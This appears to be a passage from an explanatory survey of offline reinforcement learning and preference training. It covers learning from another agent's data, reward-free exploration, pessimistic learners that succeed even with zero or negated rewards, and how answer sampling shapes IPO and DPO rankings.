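The tandem study used a relatively simple algorithm from 2015, so a newer kind of learner might not have the same problem. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, repeated the test with DreamerV3, which trains a world model, a network that predicts what happens next, and then improves its policy on sequences of events generated by that network. A world model doesn't depend on a particular task, which makes it promising for offline learning.

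Across 31 tasks in robotics and simple games, agents that learned from another agent's data generally did worse than agents that collected their own. In a small maze, only the active agent reached the goal. The places along its final route had a median of 650 visits in the data, compared with 54.5 for the passive agent, which had the complete record from the start, and 37 for the tandem agent, which saw the data in the original order. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to a loop in which the policy exploits errors in its model of the world, heads for unfamiliar places, and meets more errors there. An active agent would collect data in those places and correct its model.

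The world model is only part of the explanation. When Chen and colleagues gave the tandem agent an exact copy of the active agent's world model at every step, it still performed worse, slightly in some tasks and badly in others. Restricting the data to the more expert second half of the active agent's record lowered performance further, because skilled behaviour covers fewer situations.

Here too, a small amount of the learner's own experience was usually enough to correct the problem. Adding 10% self-generated data brought passive agents back to roughly the active agent's level. A version that collected new data only when its predictions became unusually poor needed 5.67% self-generated data on average. On some tasks, the passive agent needed no correction. In a simplified Space Invaders, for example, it learned faster than the active agent.

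Collecting its own data does not fully protect a learner from these errors either. In *MAD-TD*, Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) studied online agents that update many times for each new piece of data. The agents' value estimates generalised poorly to actions that the current policy would choose but had not yet tried. Adding a small amount of data from a learned world model made training more stable.

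Language models also tend to learn better from their own output. In *CroCo* (2026), a model trained on comparisons between its own answers improved in 10 of 14 settings. Comparisons between another model's answers raised its results by at most 1.7 points and often not at all. *Data-Efficient Autoregressive-to-Diffusion Language Models via On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that replacing a teacher model's text with the learner's own was the main source of improvement. These methods do not pass value estimates back from one step to another, so the mechanism cannot be quite the same. For preference training, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) offers the explanation that each round of training produces answers that cover the target policy better than the last round's.

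### Collecting data before anyone sets a reward

One remedy for errors caused by gaps in the data is to collect broader data. In reward-free exploration, an agent explores before anyone chooses the task's reward. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that one dataset collected this way can be enough for any number of rewards, even ones an adversary picks after seeing the data.

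For every state and step, the algorithm first learns policies for reaching that state at that step. It then collects data by running policies chosen at random from this set, taking a random action whenever a policy reaches its assigned state. From the data, it estimates the chances of moving between states, which is all it needs to plan for any reward specified later.

Some states are so hard to reach that no amount of effort produces much data about them. Jin and colleagues ignore a state if even the best policy for reaching it succeeds with a probability below some small threshold. For all other states, the data satisfy

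$$\max_{\pi,a}\ \frac{P^{\pi}_h(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)} \le 2SAH$$

where the numerator is how often a policy π takes action *a* in state *s* at step *h*, and the denominator is how often the data contain this. *S*, *A* and *H* are the numbers of states, actions and steps. This is a concentrability bound for every policy at once. With 10 states, 3 actions and 20 steps, it comes to 1,200.

The theorem holds even if rare states are ignored, because each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. If the best policy reaches a state once in a million attempts, what happens there can change the expected total reward over 20 steps by at most 0.00002. The argument would not cover a rare accident a million times worse than an ordinary failure.

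The number of episodes needed grows with *S*²*A*, compared with *SA* when the reward is known in advance. With 1,000 states, that can mean about 1,000 times as much data, apart from other factors. A learner prepared for any goal needs more data because it must estimate what the consequences of each action are, rather than only how good they are for one goal. The theorem assumes a finite list of states, so it does not directly apply to learners that work from images.

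Yarats and colleagues tried the idea with neural networks in ExORL, the framework they used for their experiments with relabelled data. They collected data in nine ways, including taking purely random actions, seeking out whatever a predictive model gets wrong, and trying to visit as many different states as possible. They then relabelled the data for each task and trained five offline algorithms on it.

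Yarats and colleagues compared two datasets for Walker, a simulated two-legged robot. One came from an agent learning to make Walker stand up, and the other from an agent exploring without a reward. They trained TD3, an algorithm with no special protection against extrapolation error, on each dataset for four tasks: standing, walking, running and flipping. TD3 performed 106% better on average with the exploratory data. The researchers suggest that diverse data leave less to extrapolate and let the learner join useful pieces of different trajectories. A dataset with only 25% exploratory data was nearly as good for new tasks as a purely exploratory one of the same size.

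Collecting wide data in this way lets whoever later sets the reward choose the goal. The same Walker recordings could teach a robot to stand, walk or run. The agent that learned to stand produced data that were good for standing but poor for most other things, which limited the goals a later learner could pursue competently, even though somebody else wrote that learner's reward.

Exploration without a reward can also miss data that a task needs. On a simulated robot arm, random actions produced better data than any of the more sophisticated methods, because those methods drove the arm outside its useful workspace. On another robot, Cheetah, even the best exploratory data left the learner well short of the best running policy. Chen and colleagues found a similar limit in 2025. Purely exploratory data often helped their offline agents, but on two difficult tasks it worked much worse than data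 from an agent pursuing the task. On one of these, making a four-legged robot run, combining the task reward with an exploration bonus could beat using the task reward alone.

ExORL is still a common test, and recent learners often train on its data before they receive any reward. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) uses it this way, and *ABI* (2026) applies exploratory recordings from four simulated environments to 20 rewards. Results are still uneven. In *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a new method scored 938 out of 1,000 for making Walker stand and 907 for walking, but only 320 for running. On one robot-arm task, six methods trained on the same data scored anywhere from 2 to 108, so the choice of algorithm still matters even with wide data.

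The breadth of a dataset is also hard to measure. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that dataset quality has no unambiguous measure and uses another algorithm's performance on a maze as a stand-in. The best data can depend on the learner too. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) found that for one pessimistic algorithm, reliable paths from start to goal mattered more than even coverage.

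A more basic difficulty is that varied data can lack the information a learner needs. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine whose alarm will either ring once, at an unpredictable time, or never ring. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between two modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves the display off. Play keeps the display showing random digits and colours, whose probabilities the agent already knows. Several common exploration bonuses, which reward rare or unpredictable observations, favour play. The resulting data look more varied but don't settle whether the alarm will ring, since it could still ring after any period of silence. If somebody later rewards an offline learner for announcing at the start whether the alarm will ring, it cannot learn from these data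 what to announce.

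## Pessimistic learners and data that override the reward

An engineer who cannot collect broader data can use a pessimistic offline learner, which is less likely to act on high guesses about untried actions. It scores each action by a low estimate of its reward, typically the average in the log minus a penalty that shrinks as records of that action accumulate, and picks the action with the highest score.

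A simple penalty is 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of times the action appears in the log. These are the scores for the log of 100 choices, and for a log ten times as long with the same proportions:

| Action | Score with 100 records | Score with 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 − 1/√90 = 0.395 | 0.5 − 1/√900 = 0.467 |
| B | 0.7 − 1/√10 = 0.384 | 0.7 − 1/√100 = 0.600 |
| C | −1 | −1 |

With 100 records, the learner picks A, which is worse than B but appears much more often in the log. B overtakes A once the log has a little over 110 records. The learner never picks C, however long the log. C's score follows the convention in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), which gives an untried action an average of 0 and a penalty of 1.

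The caution that makes the learner choose A over B, apparently a mistake, also protects it from being misled by lucky outcomes. Rashidinejad and colleagues describe a case in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while each of the others gives 1 with probability 0.25 and otherwise 0. If ten of the risky actions appear once each in the log, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them gave 1. A learner that compares only averages will then pick such an action, although its expected reward is only 0.25. With the penalty, that action's score is 1 − 1 = 0, so the learner picks the reliable action if it appears in the log at least five times.

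### Competing only with what the data cover

Rashidinejad and colleagues use a penalty of the same shape with a larger numerator, which makes it very likely that each score lies below the action's true average. For a single repeated situation, they prove that with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the learner's choice *â* satisfies

$$r(a^{*}) - r(\hat a) \le 2\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi}\,\ln(2K/\delta)}{N}}$$

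where *a*\* is the best action, *K* the number of actions, *N* the number of records and *C*_π the concentrability coefficient for always taking *a*\*. The log must have at least 8*C*_π ln(1/δ) records.

Suppose C gives no reward, so that B is the best action, with a coefficient of 10. With 100,000 records and δ at 1%, the learner's choice is at most about 0.05 worse than B. If C gives a reward of 1 instead, the same analysis gives a similar guarantee relative to B but none relative to C. The learner can then get 0.3 less reward than the best action in every round without contradicting the theorem. The paper says the learner can compete with "any covered target policy".

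This guarantee requires only single-policy coverage, which Jiang and Xie distinguish from the all-policy coverage that reward-free exploration aims for. A log of one good way to do a task can therefore be enough for a pessimistic learner.

The same idea works when the reward comes from people's comparisons. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) frames training as a game. The policy maximises its lead over the behaviour policy, while a reward model minimises that lead and is penalised for departing from the reward that best fits the comparisons. Comparisons between A and B show how much better B is. No comparison involves C, so the reward model can lower C's reward without penalty, and the policy learns to avoid C. The guarantee again depends on coverage, but here the data must cover whole trajectories. On simulated robots,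 the method did about as well as the best existing ones.

The size of the penalty determines how much the rewards count. With 1,000 records, a penalty of 3/√*n* ties A and B, and any larger penalty puts A ahead again. Rashidinejad and colleagues point out that with a very large penalty, the learner picks the most common action. This rule works very well when a skilled agent produced the log. If the best action makes up more than half of the records, the expected loss falls exponentially as the log grows. On the log in the running example, the same rule picks A forever. When there is only one situation, no penalty size is best for both kinds of log.

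Suppose someone replaces every reward in the log with zero. The scores for 100 records become −0.105 for A, −0.316 for B and −1 for C, so the learner picks A. A longer log with the same proportions would not change the choice, because the scores now depend only on how many records each option has. In a task with many steps, the same effect can produce much more impressive behaviour.

### Finding the key without a reward for it

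*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a grid of 25 squares that contains a key and some lava. The true reward is +1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other move. Of the dataset's 500 episodes, 100 are copies of a perfect route and 400 are copies of a route into the lava. Recording stopped whenever the agent touched lava, but an agent that reached the key stayed there until its 20 steps were up.

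A program that copies the most common recorded action walks into the lava and gets a total reward of −1.19. A pessimistic learner reaches the key and gets 0.92, the best possible total. It does this whether the recorded rewards are the true ones, all zero, random, or the negative of the true ones.

In the negated case, the recorded reward is +1 for touching lava and −1 for reaching the key, yet the learner goes to the key. The data contain nothing that happens after the lava, so the learner gives that position a very low floor value. If the floor is −10, the lava route is worth about 1 − 10 = −9. The route to the key is worth −0.92 and is the only route in the data that lasts all 20 steps.

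Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data over the long run a "survival instinct", though the name doesn't imply that the learner wants to survive. Plain copying differs because it takes familiar actions one at a time and can end up in situations the data don't cover.

### The constrained problem and positive data bias

The general result concerns a recorded reward *r̃*, which may be wrong, and a true reward *r*. Let *c*_μ(*s*,*a*) be 1 if the pair lies outside the support of the data and 0 if it lies inside. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves

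$$\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^{\pi}_{c_\mu} \le 0$$

where *V* is the expected discounted total, from the start of the task, of whatever quantity stands in the subscript. Since *c*_μ is never negative, the constraint means that the policy must never leave the support. Among the policies that satisfy it, the learner picks one that does best on the recorded reward.

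Nobody programs this constraint into the learner, so the proof has to derive it. A pessimistic algorithm guards against every reward function that matches the recorded reward on the data and may be very low elsewhere. One such function is *r̃* − λ*c*_μ, which subtracts λ for each step outside the data. The learner's policy must do nearly as well as possible on this function too. If λ is large enough, the penalty for leaving the data exceeds anything a policy could gain by leaving. Li and colleagues show that several existing algorithms are pessimistic in this sense.

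Staying within the data is useful only if the policies that do so are good ones. The paper calls a dataset 1/ε-positively biased with respect to a set of possible rewards if

$$\max_{\tilde r}\ \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\tilde r}(\delta)} \left( V^{\pi^{*}}_{r} - V^{\pi}_{r} \right) \le \epsilon + O(\delta)$$

for every δ ≥ 0. Here π\* is the best policy under the true reward, and Π_*r̃*(δ) contains the policies that come within δ of solving the constrained problem for *r̃*. In other words, ε bounds how far short of the best policy the learner can fall when someone picks the most damaging reward in the set.

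The main theorem combines the two parts. If the data cover the best policy and certain technical conditions hold, the learner falls short of that policy by at most ε plus a term that shrinks with more pessimism and more data. The learner's chance of leaving the data shrinks as well. The learner can therefore do well if the recorded reward is correct or the data have a strong positive bias.

The running example gives concrete values. Suppose C pays nothing and the recorded rewards can be anything between −1 and 1:

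| Actions in the data | Worst choice a wrong reward can produce | ε |
|---|---|---|
| B | B | 0 |
| A and B | A | 0.2 |
| A, B and C | C | 0.7 |

When the data contain only B, the reward labels make no difference. Each action added to the data is one more that wrong labels could lead the learner to choose by mistake, so the reward matters more when the data are diverse. Diverse data can also help a learner with correct rewards. If C's true reward is 1, adding C to the data raises the best that this learner can achieve from 0.7 to 1. The ExORL experiments showed this benefit because their learners had the correct reward for each task.

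The simplest way to get positive bias is to record only the best policy, which makes ε zero. Another is to interrupt bad episodes, so that long trajectories tend to be good ones, as in the grid. Li and colleagues prove that this works if recording stops whenever the reward falls well below its maximum, or if the recorded agent never takes an action from which even the best policy could not recover. The agent doesn't have to be an expert. Even an expert's data can lack positive bias. If the expert very occasionally takes a terrible action, a program that imitates the expert will still do well, but the terrible action is in the support, so a learner given a wrong reward may choose it.

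### Robots trained on zero, random and negated rewards

Li and colleagues tested the theory by training about 16,000 agents, including those used for tuning, with five algorithms. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic, while IQL and CQL are popular with practitioners. The fifth, the decision transformer, predicts which action the data would contain for a desired total reward and has no explicit pessimism.

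The first set of tasks came from D4RL, a standard benchmark for offline learning. Its one-legged Hopper, two-legged Walker and running Cheetah each have five datasets. "Random" data come from an untrained policy, "medium" data from a half-trained one and "expert" data from a skilled one. "Medium-replay" data contain everything an agent recorded on the way to medium skill, and "medium-expert" data combine medium and expert data. A score of about 0 corresponds to random behaviour and about 100 to an expert. The table compares ATAC's scores on six of the datasets with the average score in the data and the score of a policy trained to imitate the data.

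| Dataset | Data | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44 | 53 | 85 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| Walker, medium | 62 | 68 | 87 | 77 | 77 | 73 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15 | 27 | 102 | 66 | 77 | 48 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 15 | 19 | 86 | 67 | 67 | 42 |
| Cheetah, medium | 41 | 42 | 51 | 43 | 43 | 41 |
| Cheetah, medium-expert | 64 | 68 | 92 | 46 | 45 | 41 |

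On Hopper's medium data, ATAC did better with each wrong reward than with the true one. Hopper's true reward is for staying upright and moving forward, so negating it makes falling over quickly the best plan. Yet agents trained with the negated reward stayed up for 998 of 1,000 steps on average, compared with 457 in the data. This happened because recorded episodes ended when Hopper fell, and longer episodes had almost proportionally higher scores.

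The second set consisted of 15 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, such as opening a drawer or inserting a peg. For each task, the researchers recorded 10 attempts by a scripted program and 100 by the same program with noise added to its movements. They tested the learners on new goal positions. On the peg task, imitation succeeded 58% of the time, while ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward and 92% with the negated one. The data stopped at the time limit but treated reaching the goal as a final state in which the robot could remain. This favored reaching the goal, even though a failed attempt could collect the negated reward at each of its 500 steps.

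Shin, Dragan and Brown had independently found that offline learners trained on D4RL's robots with random or zero rewards could still do well. Li and colleagues learned of this work after submitting their paper. Shin and colleagues suggested that learners trained on expert data were in effect imitating the expert. Imitation does not explain the results on Hopper's medium data, where ATAC far outperformed it.

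### Where the data do not override the reward

Cheetah cannot fall over, so all of its episodes last 1,000 steps and their length does not show how well it ran. With wrong rewards, the algorithms mostly did no better than imitation, and on the mixed medium-expert data they could do much worse. ATAC scored 92 there with the true reward and 41 with the negated one, about the level of the weaker policy in the mix. Both policies' ways of running stay within the data, so the reward determines which one the algorithm learns. On Cheetah's expert data, ATAC scored at least 92 with every reward, an exception that the theory predicts.

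The replay datasets are an intermediate case. They contain many ways of staying upright, some much better than others. Hopper agents with wrong rewards did far better than the average recorded episode, but ATAC reached expert level only with the true reward. With the negated reward, its score fell by more than half. The score of PSPI, which is also provably pessimistic, fell from 101 to between 31 and 47.

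The success on Meta-World depended on a change to the tasks. In the original environment, every attempt lasts 500 steps, even if the robot succeeds sooner. The researchers instead ended each attempt when the robot succeeded, and they acknowledge that data from the original version would generally have no positive bias. The results were still uneven. On the drawer-opening task, ATAC succeeded 72% of the time with the true reward and 35% with zero reward, while imitation succeeded 88% of the time.

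The algorithms also differed, but not always because of the reward. CQL scored 81 on Walker's medium data with the true reward and only 2 with zero reward, but the zero-reward data also lacked the recorded moments of falling, which Li and colleagues removed whenever they used a wrong reward for Hopper or Walker. CQL also scored 2 when it trained with the true reward but without those moments, so their removal is enough to explain the collapse. Li and colleagues suspect that training becomes less stable without the signal that an episode has ended.

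The same control weakens one of the positive results. On Hopper's random data, ATAC scored 6 with the true reward and between 18 and 31 with the wrong ones. With the falls removed, its score with the true reward rose to 19, so much of the apparent advantage of wrong rewards came from removing the falls. On Hopper's medium data, the control scored 88, close to the original 85, so the main result there still holds.

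On most datasets, the decision transformer's score hardly changed with the reward labels. Even on Cheetah's medium-expert data, where ATAC lost half of its score, the transformer scored between 78 and 81 whichever labels it was trained on. This is not evidence for pessimism, because the transformer does not explicitly maximise reward.

The tuning is a further weakness because it relied on the true reward. For each dataset and reward label, the researchers tried up to four settings that affect the degree of pessimism, kept the one that scored best on the true reward, and trained ten new agents with it. The agents trained without the true reward, but someone who lacked it could not have chosen their settings this way, so the results show what the best of a few settings can do. The selection was also sometimes unreliable. On one Hopper dataset with random rewards, PSPI averaged 101 in two tuning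 runs but 59 in the ten final runs.

### Training on wrong rewards as a test

These results create a problem for benchmarks. If an algorithm scores 85 on Hopper's medium data with the true reward and over 90 with wrong ones, the first score tells us little about how well it pursues a reward. Li and colleagues therefore recommend training every algorithm on wrong rewards as well. They turn the scores into an estimate of the data's positive bias:

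$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{J^{*}}{\max\{\,J^{*} - \min(J_{\text{zero}},\, J_{\text{random}},\, J_{\text{negated}}),\ 0\,\}}$$

Each *J* on the right is the true-reward score after training on that wrong reward, and *J*\* is an estimate of the best possible score. A value near 1 means that at least one wrong reward leads to a true-reward score near zero. With 100 as the best score, ATAC's results give about 12 for Hopper's medium data, 1.9 for its medium-replay data and 1.7 for Cheetah's medium-expert data. For Hopper's expert data the estimated value is infinite, because even the worst wrong reward led to a score above 100.

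The formal definition considers the most damaging reward in a set, while the test tries only three rewards. A reward designed to pick out the worst behaviour in the data could do more harm than any of these, so the test can overestimate the bias. The estimate also depends on the algorithm, as CQL's collapse shows, and the tester needs the true reward to score the results. Still, unlike an ordinary evaluation, the test directly measures how much of a learner's good behaviour would remain if its reward were wrong.

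### Removing unsafe records

The theory also suggests a simple way to make a learner safe without adding a penalty for danger to the reward. If the data contain only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within them, a sufficiently pessimistic learner will rarely enter an unsafe state.

Li and colleagues tried this on 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, in which a simulated point or car performs tasks while avoiding hazards. They deleted every step with a safety cost, then ran ATAC and PSPI without modification. ATAC kept its total cost within the limit on nine tasks and PSPI on six. The best specialised safety algorithm for each task stayed within the limit on seven. The specialised algorithms trained on all of the data and were given the cost limit. They often completed the tasks better, however. On the easier of the two tasks in which the point pushes an object, for example, the best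 of them earned almost twice ATAC's reward.

The method clearly failed on the four circle tasks, where ATAC's costs were about three to six times the limit. Li and colleagues suspect that safe behaviour is hard to learn from these datasets, since the specialised algorithms also struggled, although one stayed within the limit on one circle task. The theorem requires the data to include a complete safe way of doing the task, and the steps that remain after deleting the unsafe ones may not add up to one. The researchers call the results preliminary. They ran each setting only three times and chose between settings using the measured costs and rewards.

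Learning from good examples alone would be valuable where collecting bad examples is unethical. Li and colleagues mention medical systems that should learn not to harm patients without anyone harming patients first, and language systems that should learn to avoid hateful speech without a collection of it. Their experiments tested neither. Language models trained on random rewards are a separate case because they generate their own data.

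### Acquired values or a constraint on behaviour?

The theorem suggests that a pessimistic learner still pursues the recorded reward, but within limits imposed by the data. Hopper agents that stay upright whether the reward is true, zero, random or negated may therefore not value staying upright, though they look as if they do. Suppose someone adds to the grid example's data 100 recordings of an agent turning on the spot for all 20 steps. Under the negated reward, turning earns 0.01 per step, or 0.2 in total, while the route to the key still earns −0.92. A pessimistic learner would now turn on the spot. It went to the key before only because no other recorded route lasted long enough.

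The edit to the Hopper data supports the same reading. Li and colleagues removed the recorded falls because a learner could otherwise fall and still stay within the data. If the agents had a settled preference for being upright, a few records of falling should not undo it.

The best counterevidence comes from Meta-World. On the task of reaching a point in space, ATAC agents with negated rewards succeeded 81% of the time with new goal positions, compared with 59% for imitation. Their behaviour therefore extended to situations outside the data, as we would expect if they had learned values. But only the goal position was new, and a skill learned on many goal positions would extend to new ones whatever the agent favoured.

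These results are therefore better described as a constraint. Such a learner could be said to value familiarity, since it avoids leaving the data whatever the reward, but the behaviour this produces depends entirely on what the data contain. A more informative experiment would let the trained agents practise with the negated reward and learn from their own falls. The theory predicts that they would soon start falling on purpose. If they kept standing, that would suggest they had acquired something more durable than this constraint.

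A constraint can still matter a great deal to people affected by the learner's behaviour. Li and colleagues propose using one by combining an imperfect reward with deliberately biased data. They also warn that if the bias conflicts with the user's intention, even a correct reward will not produce the right behaviour. In the running example, if C has a reward of 1, a learner with perfectly correct rewards for A and B will still never choose C. Li and colleagues raise the same concern about gender and racial biases in data, which may be hard to correct by relabelling the data with a different reward. They therefore ask people who publish datasets to document how they collected and cleaned them, so that others can judge whether a dataset is suitable for training.

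## Which answers people are asked to compare

Li and colleagues' simulated robots learned from recordings that came with a reward for every step. Developers of language models usually have to infer the reward from people's choices between answers, so the answers offered limit what developers can learn. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model that supplies the answers almost never writes a religious reply, the comparisons can't show how many people would have chosen it.

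Even when every kind of answer appears in the data, the proportions can decide which one the trained model favours.

### One score per answer

Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that people prefer one to the other. Because each answer has a single score, the odds multiply across comparisons. Suppose people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 in 60% of comparisons (odds of 1.5 to 1) and answer 2 to answer 3 in 90% (odds of 9 to 1). Under this model, they must then prefer answer 1 to answer 3 with odds of 13.5 to 1, or 93% of the time.

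A group of people who disagree need not behave like this. Suppose 100 people rank the three answers as follows:

| People | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
| 40 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 1 |
| 5 | Answer 1 | Answer 3 | Answer 2 |
| 5 | Answer 3 | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |

Here 60 of 100 people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, and 90 prefer answer 2 to answer 3, but only 55 prefer answer 1 to answer 3. A majority rank answer 1 first, and 40 people rank it last. Fewer people rank answer 2 first, but only ten rank it last. A Bradley–Terry model gives each answer one score, and no three scores can reproduce all three percentages, so the model fits the pairs that appear most often in the data better than the others.

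### A formula for the effect of sampling

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect of sampling in Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a method that trains directly on comparisons and doesn't assume Bradley–Terry scores.

Take a single prompt with a fixed list of possible answers. Let *P*_ij be the probability that people prefer answer *i* to answer *j*, with *P*_ii set to 1/2. The sampling distribution μ gives the probability of drawing each answer for comparison, and the two answers in a pair are independent draws from it. With unlimited data, IPO finds the policy π that maximises

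$$\sum_i \pi_i\,(P\mu)_i \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \pi_i \ln\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_{\text{ref},i}}, \qquad (P\mu)_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\,\mu_j$$

The quantity (*P*μ)_i is the chance that answer *i* beats a random draw from the sample. The second term is the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and a larger β makes it weaker. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This requires (*P*μ)_i − ln(π_i/π_ref,i)/β to be the same number for every answer, and rearranging gives

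$$\pi_i \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref},i}\,\exp\!\big(\beta\,(P\mu)_i\big)$$

For the 100 people above, *P*₁₂ is 0.6, *P*₁₃ is 0.55 and *P*₂₃ is 0.9. In this example, the reference policy gives each answer a third of the time and β is 5. The table lists the results for answers 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

| Share of the sample | Chance of beating a random draw | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 0.585, 0.530, 0.175 | 53%, 40%, 7% |
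| One third each | 0.550, 0.600, 0.350 | 38%, 48%, 14% |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 0.550, 0.810, 0.455 | 19%, 69%, 12% |

The leading answer changes from row to row, even though the people, their preferences and the training method stay the same. Answer 1 leads only if answer 3 makes up less than two ninths (about 22%) of the sample. Above that share, answer 2 leads because enough of the comparisons are with answer 3, which answer 2 beats far more reliably than answer 1 does.

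Answer 3 itself gains little from appearing eight times as often, because an answer's score depends on the share of its comparisons that it wins, not on how many it appears in. A curator therefore can't promote an answer just by adding copies of it, and would do better to add rivals that it beats easily.

Two respected voting methods disagree about which answer should rank first. Answer 1 is the Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats each rival in a head-to-head vote. The Borda count gives an answer one point every time a voter ranks it above another answer. Answers 1, 2 and 3 score 115, 130 and 55, so answer 2 wins. Sampling all answers equally always reproduces the Borda ranking. Whoever sets the sampling distribution is in effect choosing between a majority's favourite and an answer that few people dislike, though they may think they are only adjusting a technical setting.

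Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution puts the Condorcet winner first for every possible set of preferences. If the winner is already known, a distribution that samples it nearly every time will work. The winner then scores close to 1/2, and every other answer scores less because it usually loses to the winner. Nobody knows the winner in advance, so the researchers suggest estimating the preferences from earlier comparisons.

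Sampling can also push the best answer far down the ranking. In one of their constructions, the best answer narrowly beats every rival, while each of the others almost always beats those ranked below it. If there are ten answers and the sample is almost all the worst one, answers two to nine win nearly all their comparisons. The best answer wins only slightly more than half, so it comes ninth.

### Reward models and larger datasets

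Many developers use reward models or Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) instead of IPO. Like IPO, DPO has no separate reward model, but it fits Bradley–Terry scores to the comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that, even when people disagree, DPO and training against a reward model have the same ideal solution if their penalties are equally strong. This solution also depends on how the compared answers are sampled.

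There is no simple formula for DPO's policy, but Chen and colleagues derive a condition that its fitted scores θ must satisfy for every answer *k*:

$$\sum_i \mu_i\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_k-\theta_i)}} = (P\mu)_k$$

The left side is the rate at which the scores predict answer *k* will beat a random draw, and the right side is its actual win rate. Since the left side rises with θ_k, the scores rank the answers in the same order as (*P*μ), just as IPO does.

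In the example, solving the condition when answer 2 makes up 80% of the sample gives scores that imply a 56% chance that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2, close to the true 60%. When answer 3 makes up 80%, the scores imply a 21% chance. A reward model fitted to the second sample would therefore rank answer 2 above answer 1, contrary to the majority's preference, even though everyone answered honestly and nobody altered a label.

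Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would not correct this. Chen and colleagues prove that DPO's ideal solution is independent of how answers are sampled only when people's preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. They consider this condition extremely restrictive, since real judgements can depend on context or form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

### When the ranking stays the same

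A weaker condition is enough to protect the ranking. Number the answers from best to worst. Preferences are strongly transitive if, for any *i* < *j* < *k*,

$$P_{ik} \ge \max\{P_{ij},\,P_{jk}\}$$

so an answer beats a distant rival at least as often as any answer between them wins or loses. Chen and colleagues prove that under this condition IPO never places a worse answer above a better one, whatever the sampling distribution. The proof is short. Strong transitivity means that a better answer does at least as well as a worse one against each possible opponent, so it also does at least as well on any weighted average of opponents. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies the condition. The 100 people in the example do not, because *P*₁₃ would have to be at least 90% and is only 55%.

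Sampling can still affect how strongly IPO favours the best answer. In one example, three answers have true Bradley–Terry scores of 1, 0 and −3, β is 5, and the reference policy is uniform, as before. People prefer the best answer to the second best 73% of the time. If the worst answer makes up 80% of the sample and the others 10% each, the trained policy gives the best answer 1.4 times as often as the second best. If the worst makes up 10% and the others 45% each, the ratio is 2.9. The top two answers both beat the worst almost every time, so comparisons with the worst reveal little about which of the two is better.

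Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this for strongly transitive preferences that meet a further condition. Moving the sample towards better answers makes the policy more decisive and less varied. They warn that these effects can build up when the trained model repeatedly supplies the answers for the next round of comparisons. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) starts from the intuition that better answers and larger quality gaps within a pair both help a model learn. In the example with three scores, large gaps teach the model to avoid the bad answer but do little to help it choose between the good ones.

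Chen and colleagues built test cases from HelpSteer, a dataset of answers that people rated on several qualities. For each pair of answers to a prompt, they picked one quality at random and converted the difference in ratings into a preference probability. This produced 4,924 strongly transitive cases and 118 with cycles, in which answer 1 might beat answer 2, answer 2 beat answer 3, and answer 3 beat answer 1. These counts suggest that strong transitivity is common, and so the ranking often doesn't depend on how pairs are sampled. But they leave out cases like that of the 100 people, which have no cycle and still aren't strongly transitive. The probabilities also come from a formula applied to ratings, not from people choosing between the answers.

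### Answers that nobody compares

All of these results assume that every answer has some chance of being compared. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) study what happens when some answers have no chance. They assume that the reference policy supplies the answers and that people share one set of Bradley–Terry scores, which leaves out disagreement between people.

Suppose the reference policy gives answers 1 and 2 half the time each and never gives answer 3, and people like answers 1 and 2 equally. The comparisons then show only that the trained model should give answers 1 and 2 equally often. A policy that gives each of them 50% of the time fits the comparisons perfectly, but so does one that gives each of them 5% of the time and answer 3 the other 90%. DPO's penalty doesn't rule out the second policy, because it applies only to answers in the dataset.

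Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail even if its scores for the known answers are almost exactly right, and not merely correct relative to one another. In their construction, the policy gives the known answers slightly too little probability and the remainder goes to answer 3. They measure the distance from the reference policy by

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

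which is infinite as soon as π gives any probability to an answer that the reference policy never gives. The objective is the average reward minus this distance times a weight λ, so the policy's result is infinitely bad. The infinity comes from the penalty, and answer 3 may in fact be harmless or even excellent. The comparisons can't show which.

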